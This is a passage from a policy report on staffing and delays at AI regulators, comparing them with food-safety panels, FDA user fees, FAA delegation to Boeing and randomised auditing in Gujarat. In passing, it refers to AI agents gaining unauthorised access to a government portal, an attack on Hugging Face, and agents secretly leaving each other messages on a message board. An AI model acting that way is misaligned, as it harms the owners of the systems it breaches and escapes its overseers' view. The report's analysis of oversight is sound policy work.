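The European Commission couldn't use its enforcement powers until 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August and sent more detailed questions about the incidents after the scientific panel's special meeting in October.

An official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Unlike CAISI, the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, but it doesn't normally test frontier models.

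Australia learned only on 10 September that an AI agent had gained access to one of its government portals in June. Having more experts would not have let Australia investigate sooner, because nobody had told it about the incident.

| Delay | Length | Most likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI recognises its own attack, 11 to 20 July | 9 days | Weak monitoring and communication inside the company |
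| The public learns of Google's case, May to 18 September | About 4 months | Late detection, then late disclosure |
| Australia learns of the access to its portal, June to 10 September | About 3 months | Late detection or disclosure |
| The Commission waits for its powers, 21 July to 2 August | 12 days | Missing powers |
| The Commission sends its first requests, 2 to 29 August | 27 days | Legal preparation, perhaps too few staff |
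| The Commission asks detailed questions, 2 August to October or later | At least 10 weeks | Probably too few staff, and procedure |

More staff would have shortened only the last two delays, and it's hard to know by how much. The AI Office's safety unit was still waiting for its extra posts and had just begun to enforce a new law against every major provider at once. A few additional experienced investigators might have written the detailed questions in August.

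The longest delays came before any authority knew what had happened. A 72-hour reporting rule like the one in Illinois would have helped in Google's case, at least from late July, when Irregular says it told the laboratories. It would have done little for incidents that no one had noticed, so an authority would also need to require companies to monitor their tests properly and keep the records.

Employees can sometimes warn officials earlier. McNeil notes that on 31 July the Commission launched a confidential tool for technology workers to report illegal conduct. If the tool had existed in May, someone on the OpenAI team that saw the message board could have used it, and officials could have asked about the problem weeks before the attack. But the team would first have had to recognise that the problem was serious, and at that point the Commission had no power to demand an answer.

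The Commission may also interview a company's staff during an investigation. With its powers to obtain documents and access to models, this would in principle let it study the questions that OpenAI excluded from METR's inquiry, though it would still have to pay for the analysis. METR's credits were worth about $400,000, more than half of the €600,000 a year that the EU planned to spend on all its contractors' work on loss of control.

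### Outside evaluators working inside the laboratories

In September the laboratories offered outsiders another form of access. Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, and committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators from outside organisations, who work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. It is unclear how far either company had carried out its commitment by December 2026.

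METR's visits to OpenAI suggest how such an arrangement could help. The investigators spent much of August finding out which records existed and whether they had seen enough of them. An evaluator already working inside the company would have known this on the first day. One who was there in May might also have heard about the message board and asked why agents that were supposed to work alone were leaving each other messages.

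Evaluators who work inside a company don't necessarily control their findings. If the company can choose them, limit their questions, redact their reports or send them home, they will face the same pressure that Wijk and colleagues described, and probably more, because they will see the company's staff every day. A pledge is also easy to withdraw. The arrangement would be much more useful to a regulator if evaluators could report incidents to it without the company's approval.

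It could also make hiring harder for governments. If each company hired five experienced evaluators, those ten people would equal a quarter of the AI Office's safety unit. They would probably come from organisations such as METR, Redwood and Apollo Research, which governments also want to hire from or consult. Few of them would be likely to choose the AI Office instead, because METR's top salary for technical roles is almost three times the highest pay there.

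The effect might be better over several years, because embedded evaluators would gain recent experience with unreleased models, which is hard to get outside a laboratory, and some might later move to a regulator. In the short term, though, the Commission's check on experts' recent contracts with providers could keep these evaluators out of its investigations. For example, the Commission might have to reject an evaluator who had spent the year inside Anthropic under such a contract, even though she would know the company's models better than almost any other outsider.

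## What older regulators show about panels, fees, delegation and paid auditors

AI offices are only about three years old, so it is too early to know the results of their staffing choices. Some older regulators made similar choices long ago. The European Food Safety Authority relies on panels of outside scientists, the US Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies fees to review their products, and the US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of the checking. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists tested a new way of choosing and paying private auditors.

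Frontier AI models change faster than food, drugs, aircraft or factories, and fewer companies make them. Testers haven't settled on methods for evaluating them, and regulators often can't see a model before its release. These differences affect how much an AI office can learn from each older regulator.

### Food safety: scientists on part-time panels

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has assessed food risks since 2002. Its scientists advise on whether a pesticide or additive is safe, and the European Commission and the member states decide what to allow. The European Court of Auditors' *Chemical hazards in our food* (2019) describes this separation as one of the strengths of the EU's system.

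EFSA's *External experts* describes eleven panels of 11 to 21 scientists each, who serve for five years. Members spend 10 to 20 working days a year on the main meetings. Working groups, which draft the opinions, can require up to 20 more meetings. EFSA expects members to spend about as long preparing for each meeting as attending it.

The pay is modest. EFSA's *Experts' compensation guide* (2022) set members' pay from January 2023 at €150 per hour of meeting, up to €900 a day, with no extra pay for preparation. An eight-hour meeting with eight hours of preparation therefore paid about €56 an hour. A rapporteur, who coordinates the drafting of an opinion, could earn up to €900 per opinion, however long the work took.

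The Commission pays members of the AI Act's panel nothing for meetings. If it paid all 60 members EFSA's daily maximum for ten meeting days a year, it would spend €540,000, less than a fifth of what it planned to spend each year on outside safety firms. The fee would give a professor on the panel some reason to read other members' files before voting on an alert.

EFSA is much stricter than the AI Act's panel about ties to industry. Scientists declare their interests from the previous five years, and a scientific unit and the legal department both check the declaration. The main rules in EFSA (2025) are:

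| Tie | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Current job or investment in the industry | Excludes the scientist from all panels |
| Job, consultancy, management role or advisory seat outside public institutions, on the panel's subject | Excludes her from that panel until two years after it ends |
| More than 25% of research funding on the panel's subject from private sources | Excludes her from that panel until two years after it ends |
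| Her own earlier work is under review | She can't take part in reviewing it |
| Teaching or research at a public institution, in the public interest | Usually none |

A professor with €1 million for research on a panel's subject could therefore join if companies provided €200,000 of it, but not if they provided €300,000.

These rules would have changed the membership of the AI Act's panel. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, so the two-year rule would probably have excluded him when the Commission appointed the panel in June 2026. EFSA counts an institution as public only if more than half of the institution's budget comes from public bodies. FAR.AI, Apollo Research and METR probably don't meet that condition, so their employees would be excluded too, even though two of the three are non-profits.

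EFSA can invite people with conflicts of interest as hearing experts, who present evidence and answer questions but can't draft an opinion, join the discussion of it or vote. The AI Office could use the same role for an evaluator who had been paid to test a model. The panel would learn what she found, and the company would have less reason to claim that her job had influenced the result.

In exceptional cases, EFSA's director can let someone with a conflict of interest join a working group if her knowledge is essential and nobody else suitable is available. This exception never covers people who currently work in the industry or have a financial stake in a company that EFSA's work affects.

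### How well EFSA's rules work

EFSA (2026) reports that it processed 3,089 declarations of interest from experts in 2025 and found eight conflicts, four of them in pesticides. It excluded the experts with conflicts from the groups concerned. It also checked a random sample of 30 experts' declarations for accuracy and found them all complete.

People doing outsourced work were less careful with their declarations. EFSA checked 28 individual declarations for accuracy, and 14 left something out, such as a job, a consultancy or a research project. EFSA concluded that none of the omissions amounted to a conflict, but it had to ask for more information to establish this. The AI Office also relies on contractors, and it would be unwise to accept their declarations without checking some.

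EFSA has stronger means of checking for conflicts of interest than most AI bodies. It can ask for an expert's tax declaration. If she concealed a conflict, it can dismiss her and ban her from its work for up to ten years. After a suspension or dismissal, it has to review the opinions she worked on.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Recruitment errors* (2017) that 46% of panel experts had a financial conflict. That is many more than EFSA's eight cases, largely because the group defines a conflict more broadly. According to NutraIngredients' *EFSA defends independence as new data shows 46% of experts have conflicts* (2017), the group counted scientists whose employer received more than 20% of its funding from regulated interests, even if the scientists themselves had received none. EFSA looks mainly at a scientist's own work and funding.

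Even by the campaigners' definition, conflicts had become less common. On the nutrition panel, the share of members with conflicts fell from 85% in the 2012–2015 term to 48% in the next. EFSA has also changed its rules since then, so the 2017 figure is weak evidence about the current panels.

In 2012, the European Court of Auditors concluded that none of the four EU agencies it examined managed conflicts of interest adequately. But it considered the policies of EFSA and the European Medicines Agency the most advanced of the four, according to FoodNavigator's *Best of a bad bunch* (2012).

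Some critics want tighter rules. Inf'OGM's *EFSA* reports that a French ethics commission recommended a waiting period of five years instead of two, and that the European Parliament proposed abolishing the 25% threshold. Testbiotech's *Conflicts of interest taint the independence of EFSA* (2024) objects that the panel on genetically modified organisms includes many researchers who help develop such plants. Such ties can matter even when no company pays, because people tend to think well of the technology they work on, and this may also be true of AI researchers.

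But stricter rules leave fewer people to choose from. In a 2025 survey, respondents named the shrinking pool of unbiased experts as one of EFSA's main challenges, according to Food Safety News' *EFSA's biological hazards work backed in survey* (2025). This would be a bigger problem for AI, because most people who know frontier models well work for the companies that make them, whereas a toxicologist can build a career on public money.

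### Part-time experts and slow answers

In 2019 the European Court of Auditors found that several EFSA departments had major backlogs. It attributed delays in scientific assessments, including EFSA's, partly to a shortage of experts.

New panel members also take time to settle in. EFSA appointed new panels in July 2024 and answered 550 scientific questions that year and 610 in 2025. It attributes the increase partly to the new members having settled in, along with more efficient procedures and more outsourcing. EFSA appoints new panels every five years, but the AI Act's panel has two-year terms, so the Commission would be wise to reappoint most members in 2028.

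EFSA has used panels for more than 20 years, but it needs employees and contractors to keep up with the work. Its stakeholders still say it most needs to improve its speed. It aims to finish assessments 20% faster by the end of 2027 than in 2023, and it is outsourcing more work and hiring more staff to do so.

Slow assessments do less harm in food safety than they would in AI. A pesticide does not change during a two-year assessment, and EFSA can judge it by published guidance. An AI company may replace its model several times in two years.

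EFSA also gets its evidence more easily. If a company's application for a new additive is incomplete, EFSA can pause its review until the company supplies what is missing, and the company can't sell the additive in the meantime. When an alert about an AI model lacks evidence, the pause holds up the AI Office instead, and the company can keep selling the model.

### Drug reviews: company fees and special pay

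In the late 1980s, American drug companies often waited more than two years for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide on a new drug, partly because the agency had too few reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees and the agency commits to deadlines for its reviews. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a full application, whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

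The FDA planned to use the early fees to hire about 600 more people. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (2002), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office also reported high turnover among reviewers, which officials blamed partly on the workload.

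It is harder to tell whether faster reviews made drugs less safe. The Government Accountability Office found that, for safety reasons, companies had withdrawn 6 of the 193 new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees (3.1%) and 9 of the 259 approved in the eight years after (3.5%). The rates are close, but seven of those nine drugs came from the second half of the later period. With so few withdrawals, a difference of two or three drugs could change the comparison.

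*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA approved many drugs in the last two months before their review deadlines, and that these drugs were several times more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and a corrected analysis gave weaker results. A larger study by Carpenter and colleagues in 2012 still found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

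This evidence points to deadlines more than fees. A reviewer with two weeks left and one unanswered question may approve a drug she would otherwise have examined for another month. Reviewers may also leave difficult drugs until last, although the researchers tried to account for differences between drugs.

Faster reviews also help patients who need the drugs. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew had taken at most about 56,000. A late decision on a safe, useful AI model also does harm, but nobody has comparable figures for weighing that harm against the risk of a mistake.

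Fees paid for more reviewers, but they didn't make government salaries competitive. In 2016, after 24 years of fees, the FDA's drug review centre had more than 700 vacancies. The 21st Century Cures Act, passed that December, let the agency pay outstanding scientific and technical staff up to the president's salary of $400,000. That is above the middle of the AI laboratories' salary range, not counting shares.

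The AI Office would also need both changes, because fees alone wouldn't alter the Commission's pay scales. AISI has special pay but no fees.

Providers could easily afford a fee to double the staff of the AI Office's two enforcement units. At the Commission's estimate of about €145,000 per employee, another 72 people would cost €10.4 million a year. Eight providers sharing this equally would pay €1.3 million each.

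Each payer would have more influence, though, because there would be so few. Hundreds of companies pay the FDA, so it can upset one without risking much of its income. If one of eight AI providers left the EU market, the fund would lose an eighth of its income. The Commission could reduce this influence by collecting the fees centrally and guaranteeing the AI Office's budget for several years.

Even then, providers might try to use the fees to influence the office's priorities. Congress has to renew the FDA's fee programme every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. An AI regulator could accept the money without negotiating its deadlines with the companies.

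Fees also can't protect an agency from politics. In 2025 the US government announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said the cuts wouldn't affect drug reviewers, but reviewers depend on other staff.

Drug companies have a strong reason to accept the fees, because they can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and more reviewers mean earlier sales. AI companies in the EU don't generally need approval before a release, so a better-staffed AI Office mostly means they have to answer more questions.

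An AI office also could not copy the FDA's timetable. The FDA usually aims to review a standard drug in about ten months. A ten-month review of Claude Opus 4.5 that began on its release in November 2025 would have ended in September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. FDA reviewers also judge clinical trials that companies have already run using well-established methods, whereas an AI evaluator often has to invent the test first.

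### Aircraft: checks by the manufacturer's own employees

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking. At Boeing, for example, the company pays these employees, but they are supposed to act for the FAA when they approve part of a design.

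One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Several official inquiries then examined how the FAA had approved the aircraft.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised some 1,500 Boeing employees doing the delegated work, or about 33 for each member of its staff. That office was slightly larger than the AI Office's safety unit is now, and it supervised only one company.

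The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an inquiry by experts from several countries' aviation authorities, found that the FAA's staff didn't know enough about MCAS to judge it properly. It also questioned whether the Boeing office had enough experienced engineers. The FAA had kept legal authority over the aircraft but depended on Boeing to tell it which parts needed attention.

Boeing had presented MCAS as a small change to an existing system that would rarely activate. During flight testing, the company made it much more powerful, raising the limit on how far it could move part of the tail from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. According to the inspector general, Boeing didn't send certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers didn't. OpenAI's teams similarly failed to share what they knew before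 the attack on Hugging Face.

An AI company could make the same kind of late change. If it gave a model to an evaluator in March and trained the model further in April, the March results might no longer apply to the version released in May. The evaluator would need to know about the change and understand enough about training to decide whether to repeat the tests. A rule requiring companies to report every change after an evaluation would help only if someone at the regulator could pick out the important ones.

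The employees who did the FAA's work also faced pressure from Boeing. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Transportation Committee, 2020) cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the delegates who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. It also describes cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts after Boeing objected. Hiring more engineers wouldn't have solved that problem unless managers had also listened to them.

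The FAA was slow to act even when it had evidence of the danger. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash, about three months after that estimate, killed 157 people.

Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee to whom it delegates work, and the law limits its delegation of reviews of critical new features before it has examined them itself. The law also forbids companies from interfering with delegates' work. An AI regulator could divide the work the same way, leaving routine tests to the company and having its own staff check new or especially dangerous abilities.

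The 737 MAX is a worrying precedent for AI offices because the FAA had several advantages they lack. It had decades of experience and detailed technical standards, spent about five years on the aircraft, and could withhold approval until Boeing supplied whatever it asked for. It still missed the danger because the people responsible for approving the design didn't know which question to ask.

Frontier models, like aircraft, come from a few large companies whose engineers know the product best. AI companies' internal testers are even less independent than Boeing's delegates, who had a formal duty to the FAA. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host would work for outside organisations, which is an improvement on Boeing's arrangement.

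### Factories in Gujarat: auditors whom the company can't choose

Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. Until the experiment, each factory chose and paid a private firm to measure its pollution and report to the state's regulator. Illinois will use much the same arrangement for AI developers from 2028.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a test of an alternative, run with the regulator's help. Of 473 factories, 233 were randomly selected for a new system, and the other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

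Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff visited a random sample of factories unannounced to repeat the auditors' measurements, usually within weeks of the audit. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements more closely.

The old system had produced unreliable reports. Auditors reported that 7% of the factories in the comparison group broke the legal limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had made up numbers to let their clients pass.

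Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly only under the new one. These firms already knew how to measure pollution correctly, so the improvement came from the new incentives.

The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a factory from the middle of the range to roughly the 42nd percentile if pollution followed a bell curve. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator could close a factory or have its electricity cut off.

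The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A state that assigned auditors at random but never repeated their work might get a much smaller improvement. The Illinois law on AI audits contains none of the main changes.

Illinois could copy the random assignment and central payment fairly easily. If ten firms were qualified to audit AI developers and six had recently worked for a particular company, the state could choose that company's auditor at random from the other four. That is a small pool, but the company still couldn't pick the most lenient firm or threaten to replace its auditor the following year.

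In one way, AI tests are easier to repeat than pollution measurements. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but a company can preserve the exact model that the auditor tested, and a second team can run the same tasks on it. That team would need the same access as the auditor, so the law would have to give it the same right to see the company's material.

Disagreements about AI models are harder to interpret, though. If two teams measure the same chimney and get very different results, one has probably made a mistake or lied, but a second team that gets a much higher score from an AI model may just have found better prompts. Paying AI auditors to match the second team's results could also discourage them from trying unusual methods, which are sometimes the ones that reveal a hidden ability. It would be better to reward them for finding abilities that the second team could confirm.

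For an audit of a company's safety framework, the second team could check facts instead of scores, such as whether the company ran a promised test before releasing a model and whether the auditor had seen the full results. Two competent auditors should usually agree on such facts, so the Gujarat method would be easiest to apply to them.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists later tested whether more inspections would help. They doubled the inspection rate for some factories in Gujarat and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's officials were already using their own knowledge to visit the worst polluters, and the random visits found fewer extreme violations. To find the most dangerous models, an AI office would also need staff who knew which ones to inspect.
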